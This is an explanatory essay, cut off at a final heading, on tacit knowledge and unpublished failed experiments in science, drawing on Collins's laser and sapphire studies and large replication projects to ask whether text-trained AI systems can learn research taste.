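# Tacit knowledge and unpublished failures: what the written scientific record leaves out, and whether AI systems can learn it

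## What the written record leaves out, and why it matters for AI

Scientists learn from the written record, meaning papers, preprints, theses, protocols, registries and any other text or data that an outsider can obtain. They also learn from each other. A doctoral student learns to run an unreliable instrument by standing next to someone who already can, and hears over lunch which ideas the group tried and abandoned.

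Philosophers and sociologists use the term tacit knowledge for hands-on knowledge that people pass on through contact and practice, but that nobody can put, or has yet put, into words, formulas or diagrams. Unpublished failures are studied in a more statistical literature on publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to write up and publish positive results more often than null ones.

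AI has given both gaps new significance. A text-trained model gets its knowledge of science mainly from written material, so its training data includes an enormous amount of the written record but none of what researchers tell each other over lunch. Whether this leaves human researchers with an advantage depends on what is missing and what it would be used for.

### Taste as something one could learn by reading

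Researchers often speak of taste, meaning skill at judging in advance which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. One view is that taste is just the ability to predict how an attempt will go, learned from watching many others succeed or fail. If so, it depends on data about what people tried and how it turned out, and a machine should have an advantage because it can read about more outcomes than any person sees in a career.

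Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* that people build research intuition through experience, and that language models could build it more efficiently by consuming "countless research papers". To test this, they took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers (two ways of tricking a chatbot past its safeguards, for instance) and asked which did better on a set of benchmarks. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching papers. Then they tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea appeared after the model's training data ended. The system picked the better method 77% of the time, while off-the-shelf models did no better than chance. On a harder set of 45 pairs about language processing, the system scored 64.4%, and panels of five experts, deciding by vote, scored 48.9%.

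That last comparison is small, 29 correct pairs against 22, and the experts spent only about nine minutes each on a pair. Still, they could presumably use whatever they knew of their field's unpublished failures, and they did no better than chance.

A bigger worry is that Wen and colleagues paired ideas only within a single paper, so the training set leaves out ideas that worked too badly for anyone to put in a results table. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), which reports that small fine-tuned models match or beat frontier models at a similar task, has the same limit because its outcomes come from public leaderboards of published methods. However, Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had implemented, and it scored 63.6%, so its skill seems to extend somewhat to unpublished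 ideas.

Tests of research judgement in a looser sense have given mixed results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) calls taste an area of human advantage "for now", and suggests that AI systems may acquire it as they have other abilities they once lacked. The company took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone off course, and asked its models what they would do next. A judging model that could see how each session ended preferred the AI's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. Anthropic chose moments where the human had room to improve, which it says rules out a like-for-like comparison. *AI needs science's search history*, a post on the investor's blog Air Street Press and a source to use with some caution, adds that on 127 further moments where the human had chosen well, the models improved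 on the choice only about 20% of the time.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. Frontier models scored between roughly 41% and 60%, against an estimated 77% for the experts. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the test measures agreement with expert opinion, which may be wrong.

The best support for the deflationary view comes from an experiment that gave models outcome data directly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 records of real machine-learning experiments and asked language models to rank untried changes to a training recipe by how much each would help. They scored the rankings by Spearman correlation, where 1 is a perfect ranking and around 0 is a useless one. In one of their set-ups, 13 models scored between −0.362 and 0.621 without the records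 and between 0.638 and 0.896 with them, so the worst model with the records beat the best model without them. Raising one model's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved its score only from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding the records at low effort improved it to 0.892.

This supports the claim that one can learn a good part of taste from outcomes. It also makes gaps in the record more worrying, because if records of what happened matter more than reasoning harder, then missing records should make taste harder to learn.

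### The objection

In their position paper *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) criticise systems that claim to do science end to end, partly because of their training data. They argue that publishing favours conclusions over the process that led to them, positive results over negative ones, and ideas that fit prevailing theory over ideas that challenge it. A model trained on the literature inherits these biases, and more of the same literature will not restore what was left out. A search tool will not restore it either, because it only lets the model look up what people have already written.

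Their running example is the search for solid materials that conduct ions well enough to replace the liquid in a battery. They say an experienced chemist in that field knows which synthesis routes for garnet-type materials keep producing unwanted by-products that aren't listed in the published protocol. The chemist also knows which conductivity readings reflect the shape of the sample instead of the material, and which families of candidates several groups have screened and dropped without publishing the negative results.

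Bisht and colleagues call all of this tacit knowledge, but they conflate two things that have different uses. One is knowledge of outcomes, such as the fact that several groups screened a family of materials and dropped it. Anyone who knows this could state it in a sentence, and it would help a newcomer decide what to work on. The other is skill at the bench, such as recognising a distorted reading at a glance, which helps in carrying out an experiment that someone has already chosen. A model that lacked this skill completely could still choose experiments well, provided it had the outcomes.

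The position paper is also mostly argument. Its one experiment shows that 12 frontier models propose similar hypotheses, but does not measure the effect of missing records. The paper covers the natural sciences, where checking an idea takes slow physical work. It does not dispute claims of autonomy in mathematics, where a proof assistant can check a proof in seconds. It calls for annotated video of laboratory procedures, funding rules that require the deposit of failed experiments, and a public repository in which AI systems register hypotheses before testing them. If these measures would work, much of the missing knowledge is unrecorded because nobody has paid to record it.

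### What people know and do not write

The stronger claim, that some knowledge cannot be written down at all, goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." His examples were riding a bicycle and swimming, which people can do without being able to say how they keep their balance or stay afloat.

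Polanyi's explanation was that in any skilled act we rely on many particulars while attending to the whole they serve. A cyclist, for example, relies on small shifts of weight while attending to the road. We can describe what we attend to but may be unable to describe what we only rely on. When we turn our full attention to one of those particulars, we lose its meaning, because its meaning lay in what it contributed to the whole.

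Peter Medawar, who won a Nobel Prize for work on transplantation, had a different complaint. In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?* (1964), he answered with a qualified yes. He meant that papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work, not that they get the facts wrong. Howitt and Wilson (2014), who date the talk to 1963 in *Revisiting "Is the scientific paper a fraud?"*, summarise him as saying that authors write as though they had no expectations about what they would find, and that the format leaves no room for the thoughts that led to the experiments.

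Polanyi describes a limit on what a person can say. The convention Medawar describes, about what a scientist may print, is easier to change than that limit. It is also more directly relevant to taste, because it removes the reasons for trying one thing and passing over another.

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has spent decades among physicists, gives a finer classification in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001). He lists five kinds of knowledge that scientists can pass to one another through personal contact. Three of the examples below come from Glasgow physicists learning a Moscow group's method for measuring how long a sapphire crystal rings. The varnish example is from an earlier working-paper version (Collins, 2000).

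| Kind | Why it stays off the page | Example | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | The experimenter guards a trick of the trade, or the journal has no space for it | How good a vacuum to use on exploratory runs | Yes |
| Mismatched salience | One scientist does not realise the other needs telling, and the other does not know what to ask | Hanging the crystal from a very short thread | Yes, once someone notices the mismatch |
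| Ostensive | The learner has to see, feel or have someone point | How much grease on the thread is enough | Partly; film might catch some of it |
| Unrecognized | The experimenter does something without knowing that it matters | The properties of Stradivari's varnish, which his apprentices learned from him | Only after someone discovers that it matters |
| Uncognized or uncognizable | People have the ability without knowing how they do it | Speaking well-formed sentences in one's native language | Disputed |

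Concealed knowledge and mismatched salience could therefore be put into print now, with some effort. Collins expects much unrecognized knowledge to be written down too, as a science matures and people find out which of their habits mattered. He also mentions a possibility that matters a good deal for machines. Engineers can build a difficult procedure into equipment that anyone can switch on, which removes the need for the knowledge without anyone having written it down.

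In later work Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is whatever people could tell each other but do not, because of secrecy, habit, or ignorance of what the other person needs. Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Physics can describe it, but the description is of little use to a rider. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, like the changing conventions of a language or of city traffic, and Collins argues that a person can get it only by living among the people who have it. Most of what someone could write down with enough effort is relational.

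A model may be able to learn from text what people cannot put into words. Fluent speech is the standard example of knowledge whose rules people cannot state, yet language models write fluent English without having been given those rules. They picked up the ability from its traces in what people wrote. Bench skill may leave far fainter traces in papers than grammar leaves in sentences, but finding out requires testing models, because it does not follow from the meaning of the word "tacit".

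### Three kinds of missing failure

"Failed experiments" is a loose phrase, and the failures it covers teach different lessons.

A null result is the outcome of a completed study that finds no clear effect. Researchers often leave these results unpublished, which is known as the file drawer problem. Of all unpublished failures, a sound null result is the most informative about whether an idea is true. It is also the easiest to trace and write up, because the study already has a question and a method.

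A technical failure is an experiment that yields no usable result because the procedure or apparatus did not work, such as when a crystal slips or a reagent has degraded. Scientists learn almost nothing about the hypothesis from such a failure, though they may learn a lot about how hard the experiment is. Mistaking it for a null result is harmful. Air Street Press argues that if training data record only that an experiment failed, and not whether the test was too small, the reagent had degraded or the hypothesis was wrong, the model "will learn noise with confidence". Even published negative studies can leave out the information needed to interpret them. The same article cites a review of 234 such studies in leading medical journals, of which only 30% discussed statistical power, the chance that a study would have detected a real effect.

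The record also leaves out abandoned approaches, lines of work that someone dropped before they became a study anyone could report. A group may drop an idea after three discouraging weeks, or because the student left, or because a rival looked likely to get there first. Often even the group never learns what the outcome would have been. When a laboratory considers five experiments and runs one, it gets a result only for that one. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which outcomes exist only for the options that someone chose to try. A laboratory that never used an expensive microscope because it did not own one does not know whether the microscope would have helped. A model trained on the laboratory's decisions would still learn to avoid the microscope, and the laboratory's students might too.

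### Four conditions for a human advantage

Missing information does not by itself give people an advantage over machines. For unwritten science to do that, four things must all be true:

1. The information is missing from the text that a model can learn from.
2. It reaches individual researchers.
3. A model cannot recover it from indirect traces, or replace it with something as good.
4. It improves the choice of research, and not only the execution.

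The evidence has to meet all four, and most statements of the objection stop at missing text.

An unpublished failure is known at first only in the laboratory where it happened. Unless word travels, a researcher in another city is as ignorant of it as a language model is. Bisht and colleagues say that an AI system should be compared with the whole enterprise of science, including peer review and replication. That seems fair for error correction, but it works badly for unwritten failures, because scientists cannot pool what they never tell each other. An individual or a small group picks the next project, and they can take into account only the failures they have heard about.

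A model may not need the particular failures it never saw if it has records of enough similar ones. Wang and colleagues asked a model to rank changes in a set-up for which it had no records. When they gave it records they had collected from four other set-ups, the mean correlation across five such tests rose from 0.63 to 0.73. All five tests involved training small language models, though, where set-ups are much alike. Records from one set-up may be less useful for another in chemistry.

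Choosing a project and executing it are less separate than the fourth condition suggests. A sensible scientist considers difficulty when choosing what to work on, although knowing how much grease to put on a thread doesn't show whether sapphire is worth measuring. Collins proposes that experimenters report how hard a result was to get. In his sample sentence, a team needs 17 months and about 165 runs to succeed the first time, then about 7 runs for each new sample. A scientist who has those numbers, or who has been through similar work, will choose projects differently from one who has read only the finished paper and assumes the work was quick.

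## Field studies of laboratories copying one another's experiments

Much of the evidence that papers omit what a scientist needs to repeat an experiment comes from sociologists who watched laboratories try. In the best-known of these studies, *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how British physicists learned to build a laser that a Canadian laboratory had invented, and he found nobody who had managed it from written sources alone.

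### The TEA laser

A gas laser needs an electric current that spreads evenly through its gas. In the late 1960s physicists wanted to raise the gas pressure to get more power, but at higher pressures the current tends to concentrate in a single arc. In early 1970, when no other laboratory had got past about half an atmosphere, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that ran at full atmospheric pressure. The laser used pulses of current too short for an arc to build up, and sent them across its length instead of along it, which kept the voltage manageable. Physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure".

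The equipment for one of these lasers cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. An improved version, the double discharge laser, used a preliminary discharge to prepare the gas for the main pulse. It could take several weeks to build because some designs needed complicated machining.

In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to: a defence laboratory, another government laboratory and five university departments. He found them by asking at each one for the names of others. In case this missed any, he also sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, checked applications for research grants, and looked for papers that cited the original articles. These searches found no others. He interviewed people and toured the equipment at each laboratory,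 and later did interviews at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

He needed a clear test of whether a laboratory had learned the skill, and the laser provided one. As he explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), a working TEA laser produces an infrared beam strong enough to make a laboratory wall smoke. People who had worked only from articles built devices that looked like lasers but didn't work.

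None of the people Collins had spoken to by 1974 had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports. Several had tried, although the literature was by then considerable. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people moving between laboratories. Collins traced twelve transfers of information between laboratories, four of which involved people moving, on fellowships, student placements or periods of work at the source laboratory.

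Having the details was not enough to pass the skill on. Collins's interviewees twice described failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Apart from the inventors, everyone who succeeded had contact with a successful builder. Learning from a successful builder still often failed, at least at first, and laboratories followed up with more visits and calls. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins added that some learners never succeeded, even where the other laboratory seemed to hold nothing back.

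### Why the copies failed

One of the faults was a long lead between the laser's top electrode and the large, heavy capacitor that powered it. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect, but not how far apart they are. As Collins told Physics Today, a builder working from one would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long. A long lead has a high inductance, meaning that it resists rapid changes in current, and a laser that depends on very short pulses will not work with one. Builders who had visited a successful laboratory copied the metal frame that held the capacitor up near the electrode.

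This may not count as tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical critique of *Changing Order* and Collins's later writing on the laser, among other works, points out that nobody early on seems to have known that the length of the lead mattered. Builders got short leads because they copied a design that happened to have them. If so, the laboratories were passing on the layout of a metal frame, which a photograph or scale drawing could have conveyed just as well had anyone known it was worth recording.

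The laboratory that had developed one model of the double discharge laser gave out equations for the curved shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that builders had to machine them very precisely. One British laboratory found this impossible. Another had cut the shapes roughly from templates and finished them with a file, and an American laboratory had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both lasers worked. Collins estimates that collaboration between the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

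The laboratory that failed needed to hear that somebody had tried rough electrodes and found them good enough, a result that would fit in one sentence. It did not need guidance from a skilled practitioner. Collins tells the story as an example of how hard it is to pass on a craft, but it is at least as good an example of an unreported result.

The people with working lasers often could not have written better instructions, because they did not know why their lasers worked. One developer of the double discharge laser told Collins he had four theories about it, all contradicting each other. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory saw that another group's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. He said that only previous experience had let him see this. A British group outside the sample built what they thought was an exact copy of a working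 laser, could not find out why it failed, and gave up.

### The ringing sapphire

Collins's study of the sapphire measurement covers only one team teaching another, but it shows in much more detail what the learners picked up. The physicists wanted to measure sapphire's quality factor, or Q, which is higher the more slowly a vibration dies away. A bell that rings for a long time has a high Q. Builders of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors with a very high Q because such mirrors add less noise to the signal, and sapphire seemed to be the best material.

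For about 20 years Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported room-temperature Qs of up to 400 million in sapphire. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million. Some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures. Others wondered whether the Russians had better crystals, and Collins says the Moscow group did nothing to clear this up.

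To make the measurement, the experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder in a loop of thread, clamps the ends of the thread above it, and pumps the air out of the chamber. An electric field sets the crystal ringing and then switches off, and a laser tracks how quickly the vibration fades. Almost anything that goes wrong makes the reading too low, so the skill lies in reducing every source of energy loss at once. Energy can leak into the thread if the thread vibrates at a similar frequency to the crystal, or escape through friction at the clamp, friction between the thread and the crystal, or the remaining air.

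In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and shortly afterwards a Moscow physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a piece of Russian sapphire behind, and over three weeks the Glasgow group tried 20 combinations of thread and clamp on it without getting a Q above about 20 million. When they emailed him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal had never been as good as he had said.

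The Glasgow physicists could easily have taken that as an excuse, but they had watched Checkhov work and come to trust him, so they carried on. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after about 90 hours of laboratory work over a week, the team measured a Q of over 100 million. They got a similar result with American-grown sapphire, and a member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

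Collins sorts most of what the Glasgow group learned into his five kinds of knowledge, often putting one lesson under several.

| Lesson | How Checkhov worked | Collins's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Pumped for half as long as Glasgow's usual two and a half hours, and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement | Concealed, mismatched salience, or both |
| Length of the thread | Kept it as short as possible, where Glasgow had used long ones like those planned for full-sized detectors | Concealed, mismatched salience, or both |
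| Care with the clamp | Made tiny adjustments again and again | Ostensive |
| Material of the thread | Used fine Chinese silk, where Glasgow had used steel piano wire | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognized |
| Grease on the thread | Used a thin film of lard, or grease from his own skin | Mismatched salience, ostensive and unrecognized |

He thinks the groups did not pass each other any knowledge of his last kind, the abilities people have without knowing how, because both groups already shared the same scientific language.

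Greasing the thread comes closest to knowledge that nobody can write down. Checkhov greased a thick thread with lard, wiped most of it off, and hung the crystal in the thread, which left a faint ring of grease on the crystal. He then rehung the crystal on fine silk, which sat in the ring. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick and slip. When one run came out slightly low, a Glasgow physicist told Collins that the band of grease had looked a bit thin to him, and that he could tell this only from having done it before. Checkhov's other method was to grease the silk by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group started using the ear method, found that only some people had the right sort of skin, and began recording in their notebooks whose grease they had used.

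Collins's own article now puts most of these lessons in print, where any physicist or text-trained model can read them, and some had been published earlier. In a book translated into English in 1985, Braginsky and two colleagues recommended a fatty film where the thread touches the crystal and suggested pork fat. The book also has a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, although Collins notes that a reader could easily take it as a rough diagram rather than a picture to copy. Western groups could have read the book, yet Glasgow still used long threads and a commercial laboratory grease. Western groups learned from the visits which of the many printed details to take seriously, and a model that has read the book would need that guidance just as much.

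### Reporting how many attempts a result took

When Collins asked the Glasgow physicists what they had learned, their leader put patience first. Before the visits, the group would do several runs in a morning, get the same figure each time, and be tempted to accept it as the Q of the crystal. Checkhov would keep measuring for days, making tiny changes, before he believed such a result.

Collins treats patience as knowledge of how hard a skill is to learn. Someone who believed that people learn to ride a bicycle in one minute would fall off for a few minutes, decide that the stories about cycling were false, and never learn. A physicist told him that the helium–neon laser takes so much patience to line up that nobody would believe it could work unless they already knew that it did.

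For this reason, Collins proposes that experimental papers report how many attempts a result took, which he calls a "second order measure of skill". The statement with 17 months and about 165 runs is his example of the format, and he does not present it as any real team's record. It also gives the length of a run (about a day at first, later two hours) and the range of attempts on new samples (1 to 13), and it refers to a chart of the last ten samples. He admits that publishing such figures would look like weakness under current conventions, because scientists usually describe their work as though it had been effortless.

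The proposal's advantage is that nobody has to describe the skill itself. A reader who knows that a result took 165 runs still doesn't know how to grease a thread, but does know that 20 failures prove very little. Someone predicting whether a replication will succeed could use the number in the same way. But only people who succeeded would report a number. A laboratory that gave up after 200 runs usually has no paper to put it in, so the published figures would make experiments look easier than they are.

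### Plasmids, antibodies and bombs

Experiments on the frontier of physics may be unusual, but Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch studied a routine procedure, the plasmid prep, which genetic engineers use to extract small rings of DNA from bacteria. Manuals describe it, suppliers sell kits for it, and senior scientists hand it to juniors because it is dull. A newsletter summary of their 1992 chapter, *The Plasmid Prep by Kathleen Jordan and Michael Lynch*, describes some of what they saw.

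One postdoctoral researcher, called Edward in the study, followed the written procedure and could not get it to work. He asked his nine colleagues to show him how they did it. Each had a different method, all of them departed from the manual, and nobody could give him a good reason for the differences. He annoyed several colleagues by insisting that there must be one. Eventually the procedure started working for him, though as far as he could tell he was doing nothing differently. His only explanation was that he had made all the mistakes.

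That sounds like tacit knowledge, but other parts of the study describe steps and habits that seem unnecessary. In one laboratory, the head ordered everyone to follow a supplier's protocol exactly, and the results became acceptable. One technician, however, had been leaving out two steps without realising it. His results were superb, and the shortcut reduced the procedure from three hours to two, so the whole laboratory adopted it. Other laboratories had rituals, such as turning off the overhead lights while handling DNA, sterilising equipment that was already sterile, or using only certain flasks. At least some of what scientists pass on to one another at the bench is therefore probably superstition. A newcomer who learned the protocol only from the manual would miss both the useful tricks and the useless ones.

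Alberto Cambrosio and Peter Keating studied scientists working with monoclonal antibodies, identical antibodies produced by a line of fused cells. According to Collins, they emphasise that the scientists themselves describe parts of the work as art or magic, and they claim that the scientists' categories are sharper than those of sociologists. Such talk is good evidence that scientists can't explain their success, but weaker evidence that they have some definite knowledge that explains it, as Edward's case suggests.

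In *Protocols, practices, and the reproduction of technique in molecular biology*, Lynch (2002) takes it as common knowledge among biologists that a protocol does not describe exactly what people do. He examines criminal trials in which defence lawyers used this gap to challenge forensic technicians.

A skill that exists only in the people who practise it can disappear when they stop. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, apply this to bomb design, using the historical record and designers' recollections. They argue that if design work ended and nobody trained a new generation, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented, and making them again would partly require reinventing them. A newspaper version of the argument in The Independent accepts that people could reinvent the weapons, and claims only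 that it would be much harder than most people think. It also says that protracted trial and error can sometimes replace face-to-face instruction. Even in this strong form, then, the argument is about the time and effort needed to recover a skill.

### How far the evidence goes

In an interview decades later, Collins called the laser study "a very clean result" (Fetz and Collins, 2018, *Cracking the Crystal in STS*). The result is striking, but there are reasons to doubt that it is quite so clean.

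These studies cover few cases, and Collins chose them. In 1974 he called laser building "untypically suitable" for his argument, because the field was new and the scientists had learned little of the relevant skill as students. In an older field, people learn most of what they need during their training, so a sociologist would see fewer failed attempts to copy an experiment. The papers might be just as incomplete, but nobody would notice, because every reader would already know what was missing.

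It is also hard to tell what would have happened without contact. A physicist whose laser did not work could telephone someone whose laser did, and most people would do that before spending a year on trial and error. Collins accepts that a laboratory could in principle reinvent the device. The British defence laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a double discharge laser. In July 1999, an Australian group working with sapphire briefly reported that it had independently replicated the Russian results, using tungsten wire. In these cases, contact seems to have saved a lot of time but may not have been necessary.

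Scientists left some information out of their papers on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that you have done the thing, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Hosts also withheld information from visitors. They showed them only part of the apparatus, or answered every question truthfully but volunteered nothing, knowing that a visitor would not think to ask about what mattered. In 1974 Collins reported that the early articles were little more than claims to priority, and that some scientists found them more misleading than helpful, but in 2021 he told Physics Today that the journals had contained very good information about how to build the laser. The 1974 account was much closer to events, and it makes the failure of written sources less surprising.

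Later papers were better. Collins mentions one with scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special machining tool. As he wrote, an American university laboratory was trying to build a laser from it. The laboratory first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, then decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. Collins did not yet know how the attempt would turn out, though the result would have been a much fairer test of what writing can convey.

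Collins recalls in his conversation with Fetz that he had never heard of tacit knowledge when he wrote up the laser study, and added the term after a referee suggested it. He had been thinking of scientists as people learning a language or joining a way of life. Other researchers have used the term loosely. In *‘Tacit knowledge’*, Gourlay counts eight uses of it in empirical research and argues that some cover things people know explicitly.

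Stephen Turner raises a deeper objection in *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994). He argues that if a practice is a hidden understanding shared by a whole group, nobody has a plausible account of how it passes from one person to another. An observer sees only that a student's performance now satisfies the teacher, and two people can perform equally well even if what happens inside them differs. In *Taking the collective out of tacit knowledge* (2013), Turner applies this argument to Collins, arguing that Collins's evidence is about people interacting and does not establish that a group has any collective knowledge.

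Contact evidently did help laboratories with the lasers, and Turner's critique changes only the explanation. On his view, a visit probably helps because it gives the learner something to imitate and somebody to correct mistakes, and each learner then forms their own habits. Edward's nine colleagues had nine methods for the same chore, which fits this explanation better than it fits the idea of a shared skill. Turner's view also suggests that learners might get some of the examples and correction a teacher provides from other sources.

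### Making it work and choosing it

All of these studies are about getting an experiment to work after somebody has decided to do it. The British laboratories in the laser study already wanted the laser, and most of their scientists had first heard of its success from a short note in *New Scientist*. They could easily learn from print that the laser could be built, which was the fact that mattered for their choice, but print was a poor way to learn how to build it.

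According to Collins, Canadian researchers built the first TEA laser by trial and error, after people had told them both in writing and in conversation that the principle could not possibly work. A referee rejected their article about the laser as not particularly interesting.

Experimental skill also helps little in judging whether a result will be worth having. The Moscow group were the best at measuring the Q of sapphire, and they spent years on it, including the work on threads and grease, before discovering that sapphire has other properties that may make it less suitable for mirrors. Physicists in the field called this discovery "the Braginsky bombshell", as Collins mentions in a footnote.

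## Large replication projects as a test of missing know-how

Replication projects can count the gaps in published methods that sociologists noticed by observation. Replicators choose published experiments, try to write a full protocol for each from the paper, and record what they have to ask the original authors. In *Making sense of replications*, Nosek and Errington (2017) define replication as independently repeating an earlier study's method and obtaining the same results, but note that it is hard to say what counts as the same method or the same result. It is fairly easy to check whether a paper contains enough detail to repeat the method. Arguments about skill usually begin later, when the replication's result differs from the original.

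### Rebuilding 193 cancer experiments

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology ran from 2013 to 2020. Its team picked 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012, nearly all in the Nature, Cell and Science families of journals. Before the team could start laboratory work on an experiment, peer reviewers had to approve the protocol and analysis plan in a document called a Registered Report. The team completed 50 experiments, from 23 papers.

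*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) reports that the replication team could not design any of the 193 experiments it set out to repeat from the original paper alone. Only 17 experiments needed few clarifications, while 99 needed clarifications that the team rated as moderate, strong or extreme. Even in one of the easier cases, the paper left out catalogue numbers for the reagents, the cell density at a key step, and some settings for the chemical analysis. In one of the worst cases, the paper also left out how many cells the researchers injected into each mouse, how they injected them, and on which days they took measurements.

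Anyone who knew these things could have written them down. In Collins's terms they are concealed knowledge or mismatched salience, and they could often be shared by email. For one experiment on the tissue around tumours, the original authors sent stock numbers for the mouse strains, the age of the mice, injection instructions, and the number of microscope fields to photograph per slice. They also shared an assay they had left out of their paper because the journal limited the number of supplementary figures.

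However, the team could only ask about gaps they noticed, so the count leaves out what Collins calls unrecognized knowledge, which would show up only once an experiment had started.

The team rated the authors extremely or very helpful for 79 experiments (41%), and minimally helpful, unhelpful or unresponsive for 78 (40%). The reply to one request for details was that "a standard procedure was used." Authors were only slightly less helpful when the team asked for more (correlation −0.20), so workload explains little of the variation in helpfulness.

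A human who reads one of these papers has the same incomplete methods section as a language model. The human can also ask the authors for the missing details, but an organised project with drafted protocols and specific questions got little or no help from them on two in five experiments.

Numerical results were missing as well. Only four experiments had any of their original data publicly available, and the authors shared raw or summary data for another 58. The team received no data for the remaining 131, and for 53 experiments the paper had only representative images or graphs. This is a gap in outcome data, and it affects published successes. A reader may learn that a drug shrank tumours but be unable to tell by how much, or how much the mice varied.

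### What happened at the bench

Expert reviewers approved complete protocols for 87 experiments. The replicating laboratories started 76 of them, often with the original materials. Even so, 51 of the 76 needed changes after work began, and the laboratories managed to make all the necessary changes in only 21 of those 51.

In one replication of a cancer drug study, the mice developed the disease, but the glow meant to reveal their tumours never appeared. The replicators got the experiment to work by selecting the brightest cells and running a pilot study to find better timing. In another replication, at least 80% of the cancer cells had to carry an added gene before the replicators could put them into mice. They tried new cells, new DNA and changes the original authors suggested, but never reached 80% and stopped as the costs grew.

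Errington and colleagues do not treat the second case as evidence against the original finding, because a technical failure stopped them before they could test it. They also can't say what caused such failures. The original laboratory may have done something important without realising it, the replicators may have made a mistake, or the cells may never have behaved as the paper described.

Unlike most laboratories, this project published its failures, including its unfinished replications of 11 papers. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* reports that work on four of the 11 stopped before producing any experimental outcome, while the other seven produced partial results.

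The count of 50 out of 193 experiments also reflects budget limits and delays, so it should not be read as a measure of missing know-how. The team dropped some workable experiments to save money for others that were further along. In another case, they waited more than a year for a legal agreement that would let the original authors send them a piece of DNA, before giving up and remaking it themselves. The average replication took 197 weeks from choosing the paper to acceptance of the final report. The sample is also narrow, since it covers famous papers from journals with tight limits on space, in a field that relies on living cells and animals.

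### Three laboratories and 22 strains of worm

Researchers who study ageing have also disagreed, often about whether a particular compound makes worms live longer. *Automated lifespan determination across Caenorhabditis strains and species reveals assay-specific effects* lists the commonly suspected causes, which are methods sections that lack detail and differences in reagents, technique and statistics. The US National Institutes of Health and three laboratories, in California, New Jersey and Oregon, set up the *Caenorhabditis* Intervention Testing Program partly to address these problems.

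*Impact of genetic background and experimental reproducibility on identifying chemical compounds* (Lucanic, Plummer and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which laboratories agreed on a uniform procedure and followed it strictly. Each laboratory measured the lifespans of the same 22 strains in three separate trials. The researchers then used a statistical model to divide the variation in lifespan across 21,143 observations among its possible sources.

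| Source of variation in lifespan | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Species | 12% |
| Strains within a species | 8% |
| Laboratories, overall | None |
| Laboratories, for particular species | Under 1% |
| Laboratories, for particular strains | 7% |
| Repeat trials in the same laboratory | 9% |
| Plates within the same trial | 6% |
| Experimenters | None |
| Left over, including differences between individual worms | 57% |

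If some experimenters were more skilled in ways that affected how long the worms lived, the difference should have appeared in the row for experimenters. Results varied much more between repeated trials. Lucanic and colleagues say that running the same assay a month later could change the result as much as switching to another species. In some strains the trials fell into two distinct groups, one where many worms died early and one where most lived long. The laboratories looked for a cause, but investigator, site, batch of plates or reagents, and overall temperature and humidity did not seem to explain the split.

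When the researchers then tested ten compounds on six of the strains, differences between laboratories were again small. Variation within each laboratory made up 9.7% of the total, mostly between plates. This may be partly due to technique, because they applied the compounds one plate at a time.

If two laboratories each ran one trial and got opposite results, each would be tempted to blame the other's technique, even though either might have got a different result by repeating its own trial a month later. *NIA Caenorhabditis Intervention Testing Program*, a later review of the programme, suggests that the natural variability of lifespan may explain some of the field's controversies.

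Technique may still have been a problem earlier, because the three laboratories had already standardised their work and the table doesn't show how far apart their results would have been otherwise. Monica Driscoll, who led the New Jersey group, said in a statement from the Buck Institute, the Californian partner, that the results agreed because the laboratories documented everything they did in unprecedented detail. If she is right, most of the differences between laboratories in this field come from information that people can write down when they make the effort.

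### Blaming the replicator

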